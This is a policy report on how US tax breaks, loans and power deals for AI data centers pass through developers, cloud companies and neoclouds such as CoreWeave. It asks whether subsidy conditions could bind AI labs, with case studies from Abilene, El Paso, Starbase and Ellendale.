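# Public Support for AI Data Centers: How It Reaches Landlords, Utilities and Neoclouds, and Whether Its Conditions Can Bind AI Labs

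## The companies between a government and an AI lab

An AI data center is a building or campus full of the specialized chips that companies use to train and run AI models. The biggest campuses cost tens of billions of dollars. In the United States, counties, states and the federal government support data center construction with tax breaks, cheap loans and favorable power deals. Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable models, badly need computing capacity, but some of them own very little and rent it instead. The company that signs for the public support is usually the one that owns the land, the building, the power plant or the chips.

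It is therefore unclear how much of the money reaches the lab and how far any conditions extend. A county that grants a tax break may ask for sixty jobs in return, and the company that signed the agreement can provide them. But if the county or Congress wanted a say in how a lab tests and releases its models, it would be negotiating with a company that does not develop models.

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed that governments place legal duties on one group of these intermediaries, the compute providers that supply computing power to AI developers. Governments already require airlines to verify passengers' identities and banks to keep records against money laundering. Subsidies differ from such duties because companies choose whether to accept them. They also pass through landowners and utilities as well as cloud companies, so many recipients do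 not operate the computers.

### From the power plant to the model

The chain starts with electricity. A power plant's owner sells its output to a utility, the regulated company that runs the local wires, or directly to a large buyer. The sale is often made through a power purchase agreement, a long-term contract to buy a plant's output on agreed terms. Lenders like these agreements because a buyer has committed to pay before the plant is built. A data center without one buys power from the utility at rates that state regulators approve. Sometimes an AI lab, at the other end of the chain, backs a power contract. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic guaranteed up to $500 million of an American colocation provider's power contract. A colocation provider rents out space and power for other firms' computers.

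The next party is the landowner, which might be a private company, a county development authority or a federal agency. The owner can sell the site, or keep it and sign a ground lease, which lets a developer build on land it does not own. The developer gets the permits, negotiates the power connection, borrows the construction money and builds the shell with its cooling and electrical equipment.

The developer that builds a data center commonly becomes its landlord. It leases out space with power and cooling, which the industry measures in megawatts. TeraWulf, for example, has leased roughly 401 megawatts at a Kentucky campus to Anthropic for twenty years, according to TeraWulf filings cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Many data center leases are triple-net, meaning the tenant pays the building's taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of rent, so the tenant gains directly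 when a county lowers the tax. The lease also helps the developer raise money for construction. Global Data Center Hub compares the lab to a store chain that signs a lease before the mall is built, so that the developer can use the lease to borrow from a bank.

The chips may belong to a large cloud company, as at Abilene, Texas, where Oracle owns the chips that OpenAI uses, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). They may also belong to a neocloud, a company such as CoreWeave whose main business is renting out AI chips. Either one sells computing capacity under a compute contract. These contracts vary widely in how firmly they bind the two sides. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity in two clusters through May 2029, but Cape Fear Advisors notes that either company can cancel on ninety days' notice. Some of Anthropic's other arrangements are take-or-pay,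 so it owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. A separate financing vehicle can also own the chips. One such vehicle bought Google's chips, leases them to Anthropic and carries about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion.

The last company in the chain is the lab, the end user whose models run on the chips, regardless of who owns the building or the hardware. The lab holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and decides what to train, how to test it and when to release it. A landlord or power-plant owner ordinarily has no part in those decisions.

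Few real projects exactly match this chain of separate companies, each dealing only with its neighbor. In Pike County, Ohio, the Department of Energy controls part of the site, a former uranium enrichment plant. SB Energy, a developer, will build, own and operate the data center and pay for the grid upgrades. OpenAI (2026) described its role as a 20-year lease of about 8 gigawatts, on which it starts paying only as finished capacity becomes available. Nvidia, the chipmaker, is investing $1.5 billion in SB Energy and providing credit support for the land, power and building work on the first 4.25 gigawatts. OpenAI has also invested in its landlord. It and the Japanese investor SoftBank each put $500 million into SB Energy in January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers* (2026). The simplified chain is still the right place to start, because a public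 benefit has to enter at some particular link.

### What governments give

A tax abatement is an agreement by a local government to forgo part of a property's tax for a set number of years. The owner or developer normally signs it and promises investment or jobs in return. Some agreements include a clawback, which requires the company to repay the benefit if it breaks its promises.

A sales-tax exemption is a state rule that lets qualifying data centers buy servers and other equipment without paying sales tax. Chips account for most of the cost of an AI data center and wear out or become obsolete within years, so an exemption that covers replacements can save money several times over the life of one building. The saving goes first to whoever buys the chips, often a different company from the landlord.

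Faster tax depreciation lets a company take its deductions sooner. A company normally deducts the cost of equipment from its taxable income over several years, but since 2025 federal law has again let it deduct the full cost of most equipment in the first year. At a 21 percent tax rate, deducting $100 million of chips saves $21 million either way. But at 8 percent interest, getting the $21 million all at once is worth about $2.9 million more than getting $4.2 million a year for five years. Companies receive this benefit without signing an agreement or promising anything in return, so the government has no contract to which it could add a condition.

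A city or development authority can issue bonds to fund a private project. The company repays the investors, and taxpayers are usually not liable. The company pays less interest if the bonds qualify for tax exemption. In some states, it pays less property tax instead, because the authority holds title to the site while the bonds are outstanding.

The federal government can lend to a company directly, at close to its own borrowing cost, or guarantee a private loan by promising to repay the lender if the borrower cannot. Either way, the borrower pays less interest than a bank would charge for the same risk without that support. In this chain, the borrower tends to be a power company, such as the owner of the Crane reactor in Pennsylvania.

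A special electricity rate is a price or set of terms that a utility offers to a large customer but not to its ordinary ones, generally with regulators' approval. It may cost the treasury nothing, but if the rate doesn't cover the cost of serving the data center, other customers or the utility's shareholders pay the difference.

### Who signs, who gains and who controls the model

Each of these benefits raises three questions: who signs for it, who ends up with the money, and who controls the model. The company that signs is the recipient, and it owes the government whatever it promised. A company that gains without having signed is an indirect beneficiary. People often treat the three questions as one, as when a headline announces a tax break "for OpenAI" that a developer applied for.

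The company that signs a subsidy agreement, the company that gets the money and the company that controls the AI model can be three different companies. In an invented example, Alder Properties owns a data center on which the property tax would be $10 million a year. The county agrees to halve the tax for ten years, and Alder promises sixty jobs. Alder has leased the building to Birch Cloud on triple-net terms, so Birch pays the property tax and saves $5 million a year. Birch keeps the savings because it rents the chips inside to Cedar AI, which controls the model, at a fixed price agreed a year before the tax deal.

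Small changes in the contracts would change who gets the money. If Alder had known about the abatement when it set the rent and had charged $2 million a year more because of it, Birch would keep only $3 million. The price pass-through, which is the share of a subsidy that reaches the next party through a lower price, would then be 60 percent. If Birch had instead agreed to charge Cedar its actual costs plus a margin, most or all of Birch's saving would go to Cedar, even though Cedar had never spoken to the county.

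The duties attached to a subsidy pass between companies separately from the money. Suppose the county adds a condition to the abatement that whoever trains a model in the building must publish its safety tests before release. Cedar has not agreed to this. If Cedar doesn't publish, the county can take money back from Alder, but Alder can demand compliance only if its lease with Birch provides for it, and Birch can demand it only if the compute contract with Cedar does. A term that obliges the recipient to impose a duty on its own tenants, customers or contractors is a flow-down clause. Here the duty must appear in two successive contracts, both of which predate the abatement. Without these clauses, Cedar could receive the whole subsidy with no obligation to publish. If the contracts did include them but fixed Cedar's price, Cedar could have to publish without getting any of the subsidy, and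 it might then reconsider staying in the building.

### Labs that own and labs that rent

Some companies fill all of these roles themselves. Google and Meta build and run data centers and train models in them, as does xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. If such a company signs a tax abatement agreement for its own site, the same firm, or one of its subsidiaries, signs the agreement, receives the benefit and develops the model. Heim and colleagues saw that in-house computing could become a loophole in rules for compute providers, so they counted it as provision too. A lab could then not escape the rules by calling its usage internal.

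Ownership is a matter of degree, though. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*, reports that Meta has moved $279 billion of data center leases off its balance sheet and that Google guarantees $44 billion of rent on buildings it will not own. SpaceX has become a supplier to its rivals. It had trouble linking its Colossus 1 site to its other data centers, including connection delays and mismatched chips, and rented the site to Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, which cites Bloomberg. By October, Anthropic had signed deals with SpaceX worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Public support for a SpaceX site may therefore benefit SpaceX's own models at first and a competitor's later.

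Anthropic is the clearest example of a lab that rents computing capacity. Global Data Center Hub found in Anthropic's IPO prospectus that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and, by the end of June, had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. In an amended filing in November, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

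Announcements can obscure who owns the data centers. Anthropic (2025) presented its work with the developer Fluidstack in Texas and New York as a $50 billion investment in infrastructure. Forlini describes a newer program, Anthropic Direct, as Anthropic essentially setting up its own data centers, but according to the same article, partners secure the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic pays rent. Anthropic will also be the anchor tenant of Theseus Infrastructure, a venture for sites dedicated to the lab. Macquarie (2026) announced that its funds and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, will own the venture and supply most of the equity.

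Anthropic Direct does shorten the chain. Anthropic leases the chips itself and has partners host them in dedicated buildings, which removes the cloud company but keeps the landlord. In the invented case, Cedar would rent directly from Alder, and a condition on the building would need to pass through one contract instead of two.

OpenAI has gone back and forth on having its own data centers. It had hoped to make a site in Milam County, Texas, its first self-built data center, but SoftBank wanted to own it, and after months of negotiation the job went to SB Energy, Tom's Hardware reported. In the spring of 2026, a person involved said that OpenAI had sidelined data centers of its own, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. Then in July, an OpenAI affiliate, Octans GA LLC, paid $773.6 million for about 1,440 acres in Effingham County,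 Georgia, according to Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI paid $773M for Effingham land, records show* (2026). The county's development authority sold the land, but more than half of the money went to a private developer or to others on its behalf.

By late 2026 one of the two big renting labs, OpenAI, owned the land for a site. In *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026), the company said it was designing and developing the campus itself and contracting directly with the utility, Georgia Power, for 3.2 gigawatts between 2028 and 2032. It also said the financing and operating model remained open, so a landlord could still enter the chain as owner of the building. Local opponents may stop the project before that. By November plaintiffs had asked a judge to void the land deal and the county had tabled the site plan, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Paid $773.6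 Million for Effingham County Land, Records Show* (2026).

A lab that owns its data center does deal directly with local government. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, conceded in Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026) that companies will win approval for such projects only if they treat communities well. OpenAI offered the county commitments on electricity rates, water, $80 million in community benefits and a yearly independent audit, but none on how it builds or releases models. Octans, an affiliate that may own little else, bought the land, so a county that wanted a promise about models would still have to get OpenAI itself to sign or guarantee it.

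## Local and state tax breaks: agreements and tax records

OpenAI uses Oracle's chips at a campus in Abilene, Texas. Lancium, a Houston energy technology company, owns the campus and leases part of it to Crusoe, a developer that is building eight data center buildings there. Oracle leases the buildings for 15 years. The campus is the flagship of Stargate, the data center program that President Trump announced with OpenAI and Oracle in January 2025. The campus's local tax breaks predate that announcement. The city and county approved the project in 2021, when Lancium was the only company in the deal.

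### How the Abilene agreements grew

The original plan was for a campus of 200 megawatts that could grow to more than a gigawatt, according to *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021), an announcement by the Development Corporation of Abilene, the city's economic development agency. Lancium was to invest $2.4 billion over 20 years and create 57 jobs. It also had more than 800 acres annexed into the city, which allowed Abilene to collect property tax there and therefore to reduce it.

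Officials revised the deal several times as the project grew. They amended Lancium's agreements in June 2024, and that November they announced Crusoe's first two buildings, with $3.4 billion of investment and 100 jobs. *Lancium’s Clean Campus through Crusoe’s 998,000 Square Foot Data Center Project* (2024), the development corporation's announcement, described the tenant only as a Fortune 100 company. In March 2025 the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) expanded the plan to as many as eight buildings.

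The agency gave the fullest account of the tax agreements in its state award entry for the project, *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025). It named Oracle as the tenant, put the project at $47 billion, 4 million square feet and 400 direct jobs, and explained that the amended abatements made room for "additional development partners, like Crusoe". The tax break could therefore extend to companies that had no part in the 2021 negotiations.

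OpenAI didn't have to sign partly because Texas abatement agreements are made with the property's owner, and OpenAI has no property in Abilene on which taxes could be abated. Under Chapter 312 of the Texas Tax Code, a city or county can make such an agreement for at most ten years, according to the Texas Comptroller. The owner must make specific improvements to the property, and only the value added by those improvements can be exempted from tax.

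In August 2025 the city council replaced the campus-wide arrangement with separate agreements for individual buildings. The available account of that meeting, *City Council approves 14 tax abatement agreements for development projects* (2025), was machine-generated from a video recording and garbles Lancium's name, so its details need checking against the signed documents. It reports 14 agreements, apparently two covering Buildings 1 and 2 together and two for each of the other six. Two further amendments removed all eight buildings from Lancium's original agreement.

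How the two ten-year agreements fit together affects who counts as a recipient. They could cover the same building one after the other, which would match the 20-year period in officials' revenue estimates. Or one could cover the building and the other the equipment inside it. In that case Oracle, which owns the chips, may have signed its own agreement and would then owe the city whatever it promised there.

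The machine-written summary lists four main terms, which are the percentage of tax abated, the number of employees, the capital investment and the length of the agreement. The development corporation's public targets are at least 50 jobs in each building, $47 billion of investment and 4 million square feet. Crusoe's reported minimum investment was $2.4 billion, about 5 percent of the announced total. If that minimum applies to the whole project, Crusoe could meet it while investing far less than the public target.

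None of these terms concerns how anyone trains, tests or releases a model. The council also clarified that tenants and assignees would face no penalty if the developer or lessee defaulted, so the city could not penalize Oracle if Crusoe missed a hiring target. Oracle might still pay more if the city canceled the abatement and the lease made Oracle responsible for the property tax. The known terms give the city no claim against OpenAI, which is further removed from the agreement than Oracle.

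### What Abilene gives up each year

Hunt, McAfee and Walden (2026) reported in *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* that the Abilene council gave "Stargate" an 85 percent tax abatement. Crusoe reportedly signed the agreement. The abatement's value also depends on the tax rate and the appraisal district's valuation of the property.

The city's own revenue forecast allows an estimate. In *Project Radiance* (2025), the Development Corporation of Abilene forecast that the eight buildings would bring the city $22.6 million and the county $18.0 million in property tax each year for 20 years. It didn't specify whether those amounts were what remained after the abatement. If they were, and the city keeps 15 percent of the normal tax, the sum is:

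- Full city tax: $22.6 million ÷ 0.15 = $150.7 million a year
- City tax forgone: $150.7 million − $22.6 million = $128.1 million a year

The county's percentage is less certain. If it is also 85 percent, the county would give up $102 million a year, and the two governments together would give up about $230 million a year, or $575,000 for each of the 400 promised jobs.

If the forecast instead shows the tax before the abatement, the two governments would give up far less, $34.5 million of $40.6 million a year, and collect only $6.1 million. Oracle's account points to the larger estimate. Its representatives told Hunt and colleagues that Abilene would get about $30 million a year even with the tax break, although that figure included money from the influx of workers.

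A rough check against property values also supports the larger estimate. If the city and county together charge 1 percent of a property's taxable value, full taxes of $270.7 million would imply about $27 billion of taxable property, while full taxes of $40.6 million would imply about $4 billion. The $27 billion figure is more consistent with a $47 billion project, even allowing for chips that lose value quickly.

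But the appraisals could turn out much lower than the construction budgets. Oracle has protested a $200 million valuation of the campus's first phase as too high, according to Que Onda Magazine's *Oracle Seeks Lower Tax Bill on Massive Texas Data Center*. At the same assumed 1 percent rate, a $200 million property would owe the city and county $2 million before any abatement. The protest also suggests that Oracle bears at least some of the tax, since a tenant would have little reason to contest a bill its landlord paid in full.

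Local schools have more at stake in that dispute than the city does. According to the comptroller's guidance, school districts in Texas may not enter into abatement agreements. If Oracle got the valuation cut by $50 million, the school district would lose the tax on the full amount, while the city would lose the tax on only $7.5 million because it had already given up the tax on the other 85 percent.

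Abilene's expected revenue is large for a city of about 126,000 people. The development corporation's forecast equals 32 percent of the city's property tax budget and 25 percent of the county's. A city that relies on that money will hesitate to cancel the agreement over a broken promise, even if the contract allows it. The forecast also leaves out costs to residents. Hunt and colleagues reported that average rent had risen nearly 50 percent in a year, to almost $2,600 a month. Many residents blamed the influx of workers, though a case manager at a homeless shelter was unsure that the data center was the cause.

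### When Microsoft took the expansion

In March 2026 OpenAI declined to expand at Abilene, and Microsoft took the two additional buildings. The site had been planned for OpenAI and Oracle, and Nvidia and Meta reportedly showed interest before Microsoft secured it, according to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*. Crusoe remained the developer. Workers had already begun clearing the land in November 2025. Epoch AI expects the two buildings to open in September and November 2027, with 672 megawatts of power for computers and a total cost of $25.5 billion.

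The agreements for Buildings 1 through 8 don't cover this expansion. Crusoe calls it a new, dedicated campus, and CoStar, a real estate data company, places it next to the Stargate site. A construction filing with TDLR, the Texas licensing department, describes a tenth data center on the south side of the developed site. This data center may be one of Microsoft's two. According to the filing, it costs $6.3 billion, its owner is Abilene DC10, LLC, and the tenant is not funding construction.

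Lancium's original abatement could still apply to Microsoft's buildings. The council removed Buildings 1 through 8 from that agreement but presumably left in the rest of the land it covered. If Microsoft's buildings stand on that land and meet the agreement's terms, the tax break could have stayed with the site when the user changed from OpenAI to Microsoft. If they stand outside it, Crusoe or another owner would need a new agreement for a tax break. Public accounts don't show whether the buildings stand on that land.

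The answer could be worth about $54 million in the first year, which is what an 85 percent abatement of an assumed 1 percent city and county tax would save on a $6.3 billion building. The change of user also shows a problem with conditions on models. A promise that OpenAI made in its own name would stop covering the site when OpenAI left, whereas a promise attached to the property could also apply to Microsoft, provided the owner wrote it into the lease.

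### When a model builder gets the tax break

Meta is building its own data center in El Paso, Texas, with an unusually long tax break. Planetizen's *Texas cities and counties forgo $1 billion in taxes to data centers* (2026), a republished Texas Tribune investigation, found that the city and county had waived 80 percent of the property tax for 35 years. Meta must create and maintain 50 jobs. Local officials put the benefit at $550 million when the planned investment was $1.5 billion, but the project has since grown to more than $10 billion.

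The original estimate works out to $15.7 million a year. The city now expects to keep $16.7 million a year from Meta. If that is the 20 percent it still collects, the full city tax would be $83.5 million a year, and the city alone would be giving up about $67 million of it. A percentage abatement without a dollar cap grows with the project, but Meta's job requirement has stayed at 50.

El Paso officials dealt with a company called Wurldwide, LLC, and learned only later that it was Meta. Local leaders signed nondisclosure agreements that kept the negotiations off public meeting agendas. Ricardo Samaniego, the county's top elected official, said Meta's lawyers told local leaders that the data center might go elsewhere without the tax break. Officials who can't check whether such a threat is real are in a weak position to ask for more. In June 2026, after hundreds of residents had shown up to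 object, the city council considered backing out.

Wurldwide is also the party named in the City of El Paso's tax abatement agreement. It has seven years from the start of vertical construction to complete the project, which counts as complete once Wurldwide has a certificate of occupancy for at least part of the site. The city can use its own building records to check whether Wurldwide has met the deadline. For a promise about AI models, the city would need Meta's signature or guarantee, just as Effingham County would need OpenAI's.

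SpaceX, which now includes xAI, is seeking a tax abatement in its own name for a $24 billion data center at Starbase, the small Texas town where it has its headquarters (Hiar and Webb, 2026, *Musk seeking tax breaks for $24B data center in SpaceX’s hometown*). The company says it would build, own and operate both the computing facility and a gas-fired power plant. The city commission, two of whose three members are SpaceX executives, will consider the request at a hearing on December 9.

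At Starbase, then, the city could ask for commitments about models without going through a landlord. But the commissioners have little reason to bargain hard with their own employer. Even a firm agreement might not cover every model run there if SpaceX later rented the site out, as it did with Colossus 1.

| Site | Recipient | Local benefit | Main promises | Tenant | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
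| Abilene, Buildings 1–8 | Lancium at first, then Crusoe; possibly Oracle for equipment | Reported 85% city abatement; county share unclear | Investment and jobs | Oracle | OpenAI |
| Abilene expansion | No confirmed recipient; Crusoe is the developer | None confirmed | None confirmed | Microsoft | Probably Microsoft |
| El Paso | Wurldwide, LLC, a Meta company | 80% for 35 years | 50 jobs; completion deadline | None; Meta's own site | Meta |
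| Starbase | SpaceX, if approved | Abatement under review | To be decided | None announced | Probably SpaceX |

Crusoe is again acting as the developer in Haskell County, Texas, where a 2026 agreement is with a "Project Entity" that would build one or more data centers, starting with a phase of about $1 billion. The abatement covers servers as well as buildings but excludes the part of the tax that repays county debt. The agreement also records that the entity would not build the project without the tax break. That statement gives the county a justification for the deal, but it comes from the company that benefits and doesn't prove that the project would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

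### What the local records leave out

The Tribune found 53 local agreements across Texas, covering 34 data centers and worth at least $1 billion in forgone tax. They guaranteed 465 jobs, which works out to more than $2 million of forgone tax per guaranteed job. Roughly half required no jobs. Companies say they expect to create many hundreds more, and some officials point out that data centers remain among their largest taxpayers. A city can gain revenue from a project even after an 80 percent abatement if the land would otherwise stay empty, but it gains nothing from the abatement itself if the company would have come anyway.

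The true number of agreements is probably higher. Reporters had to go through every local tax contract the comptroller had compiled, because the office doesn't track data centers separately. Shell companies made the search harder. Meta used the name Winner, LLC in Fort Worth, which expects to rebate at least $271 million over 20 years. Many local governments also failed to report details the state requires, such as a deal's value and information about the company.

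The 34 data centers with known local agreements make up less than 6 percent of the nearly 600 operating and planned sites the Tribune had earlier identified in Texas. Some of the others may be too early in planning to have an agreement, and some may have agreements that were not counted. Still, a policy that imposed conditions only through local abatements would miss much of the industry.

Texas law also limits each abatement to ten years, so a benefit lasting 35 years, like El Paso's, probably needs another legal instrument as well. Chapter 380 of the state's Local Government Code lets cities offer grants and rebates with fewer restrictions, and a count of formal abatements would leave these out. San Angelo is negotiating a Chapter 380 agreement for a proposed 600-megawatt campus, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *The San Angelo Data Center Will Qualify for a Huge Tax Incentive*.

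### The Texas sales-tax exemption

Texas's sales-tax exemption now costs more in one year than all the known local agreements combined, which total $1 billion over many years. *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break* (Cobler and Mahajan, 2026) reports from state figures that the exemption cost the state between $5 million and $30 million a year from 2014 to 2022, then more than $150 million in 2023. In 2026 the state is forgoing at least $1.3 billion.

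Three years ago, the state comptroller's office projected that the exemption would cost about $180 million for the 2027–2028 budget period. It now projects $3.2 billion over two years, nearly 18 times as much. Lawmakers approved the exemption more than a decade ago, when data centers were smaller and needed less equipment.

The exemption removes the 6.25 percent state sales tax, so the forgone revenue can be used to estimate how much companies are buying. Dividing $1.3 billion by 0.0625 gives $20.8 billion of untaxed purchases in 2026, and the same calculation for the two-year projection gives $51.2 billion. The eight Stargate buildings and Microsoft's two in Abilene are together expected to cost about $72.5 billion. Not all of that is taxable equipment, and the spending stretches over several years, but the size of these two projects in one city makes it plausible that the official figure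 is a vast underestimate, as Cobler and Mahajan argue.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that wants Texas to repeal the exemption, says that to qualify in the "large" category, a data center must have a single occupant and at least 250,000 square feet, 20 megawatts of transmission capacity, 40 jobs and $500 million of investment over five years. Those minimums work out to one job per $12.5 million invested. An AI campus can invest many times the minimum without having to promise more jobs.

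The exemption can benefit several companies at the same site. San Angelo LIVE! reported that it would lower equipment and electricity costs for both the developer and its future tenants. At Abilene, Oracle would likely claim the exemption on the chips, which are the largest purchases, while Crusoe would save on equipment it bought for the buildings. The exemption saves $625 million on $10 billion of chips. Any benefit to OpenAI depends on the prices Oracle charges it.

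The statewide total shows that the benefit is large and growing, but it doesn't divide the money among developers, cloud companies and labs. To work out how much public support Oracle received for serving OpenAI, a legislator would need purchase records for each company, matched to the building and to the customer using the machines.

### Whether an exemption is a subsidy

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that such an exemption is not a subsidy, because servers are business inputs. In the standard theory, a sales tax should fall once, on what consumers buy. Suppose a cloud company pays $62.50 in tax on $1,000 of servers and passes that on to a shop, which raises its own prices to cover it. The shop's customers then pay sales tax on the $62.50, or about $3.91 of tax on a tax, which economists call pyramiding. On this view, a well-designed sales tax would exempt all business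 equipment, so a data center's exemption only corrects a flaw in the tax.

But Texas grants this exemption selectively. A small company that buys its own servers doesn't qualify, because the exemption requires hundreds of millions of dollars of investment, though its servers are business inputs too. Texas may also never tax the final product, because many of a model's users live in other states or countries. The exemption may be sound policy when compared with an ideal sales tax, but it gives large data centers an advantage over other Texas businesses that pay tax on similar purchases.

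Cato's argument for exempting business equipment in general is persuasive. It is weaker for an exemption with a high investment threshold, and it doesn't apply to the property-tax deals in Abilene and El Paso, where other property owners still pay the full rate. For setting conditions, what a tax break is called matters less than whether the company would otherwise owe the tax. Texas already requires jobs and investment in return for its sales-tax exemption, so it could in principle set other conditions.

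Texas may not have the exemption to bargain with for much longer. *Texas leaders question data center tax breaks* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that lawmakers were reevaluating the exemption because its costs had far exceeded the original projections. Joan Huffman, who chairs the state Senate's finance committee, called the new figures "unsustainable" and said she might file a bill to repeal it. The legislature meets in January. Other states repealed their exemptions in 2026, although Virginia, where a tenant can hold an exemption certificate, kept its own.

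Public Citizen also wants to end local tax breaks, though it acknowledges that local governments use development agreements to gain leverage over projects. Repeal would raise revenue if companies kept building, but a state could no longer withhold the tax break from a company that refused its conditions. A narrower exemption could preserve that leverage at a lower cost.

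## CoreWeave and other neoclouds: leases and securities filings

At many sites that serve AI labs, a neocloud buys the chips, so it is the first to benefit from a sales-tax exemption like the one in Texas. CoreWeave is one of the easiest neoclouds to study because it must publish its accounts as a publicly traded company and because one of its landlords has published a lease.

### How CoreWeave pays for its chips

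CoreWeave typically leases a building with power and cooling, borrows money to fill it with chips, and sells the computing capacity to a few large customers for several years at a time. Most of its contracts are take-or-pay, so lenders can lend against the contract payments as well as the chips. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes tying the company's spending to long-term contracts as a new way to finance the build-out.

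Public benefits can enter at each of these steps, through the building, the chips or the power. CoreWeave may not receive all of these benefits, because its leases determine which costs it pays.

The amounts are large for a company of CoreWeave's size. Its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the report for the first quarter, lists about $24.9 billion of debt and $10.1 billion of operating lease liabilities at the end of March 2026. Customers had also paid it $7.5 billion for services it had not yet delivered. CoreWeave spent $7.7 billion on property and equipment that quarter, nearly four times its revenue.

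CoreWeave's revenue had reached $3.66 billion by the third quarter, but the company still lost $709 million after paying $846 million in net interest, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). It plans capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026. If half of that went on equipment that would otherwise face a 5 percent sales tax, exemptions would save about $950 million, more than the quarter's net interest. CoreWeave has also ruled out new unsecured debt for now, according to Dina's *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (2026). That makes it more dependent on loans backed by its chips and customer contracts.

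Those contracts are with very few customers. Microsoft provided 67 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, up from 62 percent in 2024, according to annual report figures reproduced in an anonymous wiki, *Wiki/Primary documents*. When CoreWeave (2025) announced its third-quarter results, OpenAI had committed to spend up to about $22.4 billion and Meta up to about $14.2 billion. CoreWeave's backlog, its contracted revenue not yet earned, was $55.6 billion then and has since grown to about $132.5 billion.

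These totals are maximums that depend on CoreWeave delivering the capacity. They also don't always show who the end user is. Microsoft, for example, can use CoreWeave's chips for its own models or resell the capacity to another company, which would put Microsoft between CoreWeave and the end user.

### The Ellendale lease

In June 2025 Applied Digital, a data center developer, announced two leases with CoreWeave at its campus in Ellendale, a North Dakota city of about 1,100 people. Applied Digital (2025) said the leases covered 250 megawatts for about 15 years and that it expected about $7 billion in revenue from them. That averages $467 million a year, or about $156 a month per kilowatt. CoreWeave had an option on another 150 megawatts, and in August it signed a third lease, for Building 4.

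Applied Digital published the third lease, with redactions, in its *Form 8-K/A* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator. The $7 billion doesn't include this lease, but the same two companies negotiated all three within about three months, so the first two probably have similar terms.

CoreWeave rents six data halls of 25 megawatts each in Building 4. It pays a fixed rent for each kilowatt of contracted capacity, whether or not it uses that capacity. It can leave early only if it pays all the rent for the rest of the term.

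Under the lease, Applied Digital pays the property tax on its land and building, unlike a landlord with a triple-net lease. If Ellendale cut that tax, Applied Digital would keep the savings unless the companies had already agreed on a lower rent because of the cut. CoreWeave pays the taxes on its own equipment and any sales or excise tax on the rent and electricity.

The published text contains no reference to a tax abatement or other public incentive. That fits the public position of Applied Digital, whose regional affairs director, Dave Nehring, said the company should pay property tax like any other industrial user (Dura, 2026, *Officials tout population growth, larger tax base, other benefits of data centers*). Nehring expected the company to owe more than $25 million a year across North Dakota by 2028 or 2029. That is about 5 percent of the average yearly rent from the first two Ellendale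 leases alone, so even a complete abatement would only modestly affect what CoreWeave pays.

A discount on electricity would reach CoreWeave much more directly, because it pays for the power the building uses, including in common areas. If the data halls ran at full load all year, a discount of $10 per megawatt-hour would save it about $13 million. With the utility's agreement, CoreWeave can also take over the landlord's power contract or sign its own. It would then receive any special terms in that contract, and the utility or its regulators could negotiate conditions with CoreWeave instead of Applied Digital.

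### What the lease would do with a condition on models

CoreWeave may use the space for computer equipment and "general datacenter use", which does not limit what the computers do. Its use must comply with the law, which the lease defines unusually broadly to include "covenants, conditions and restrictions now or hereafter affecting the Property". CoreWeave could therefore have to obey a restriction that a city attached to the land, even one that took effect after the lease.

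However, in another clause Applied Digital promises not to do anything, without CoreWeave's consent, that would lead to laws limiting the use of the building as a data center. If Applied Digital accepted a restriction on AI training in return for a subsidy, CoreWeave could argue that it had broken this promise. A condition that the government imposed against the landlord's wishes would be less open to that argument.

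The rules on subletting affect whom a duty could apply to. CoreWeave generally needs the landlord's consent to sublet, which the landlord can't unreasonably refuse. It doesn't need consent for colocation, in which customers install their own equipment in the building. Its contracts with those customers must comply with the lease and the law, and CoreWeave must ensure that their use of the space does too. This flow-down clause could extend a restriction on the use of the building to a colocation customer.

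It is much less clear that the clause would reach a lab such as OpenAI if it rents CoreWeave's own chips and uses them remotely. The lease separately defines customers who receive services from the building, but no unredacted clause uses that definition. CoreWeave would still have to use the building lawfully, so a restriction on what the machines may run could affect such a lab indirectly. A duty to publish safety tests before a release would be harder to impose this way, because the lab decides on releases outside the building.

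If CoreWeave broke such a restriction and didn't fix the problem after a warning, Applied Digital could end the lease. At the average rate of the first two leases, Building 4 would bring in about $280 million a year. A landlord is unlikely to give up that rent over a tenant's customer unless it would otherwise lose something comparable.

Some of the terms that would answer these questions are not public. The filing redacts the rent per kilowatt, the start and end dates, the limits on each side's liability and the transfers that need no consent. It also omits the schedules, including the one that details the power charge.

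### A new tenant for the first two buildings

In March 2026 CoreWeave moved most of the first two leases to a subsidiary, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, LLC. The subsidiary took over the whole 150-megawatt building and two of the four data halls in the 100-megawatt one, according to Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2026). The subsidiary's debt received an investment-grade rating of A3, while CoreWeave itself was rated BB, below investment grade. A subsidiary can borrow more cheaply than its parent if lenders trust its customer more than they trust the parent.

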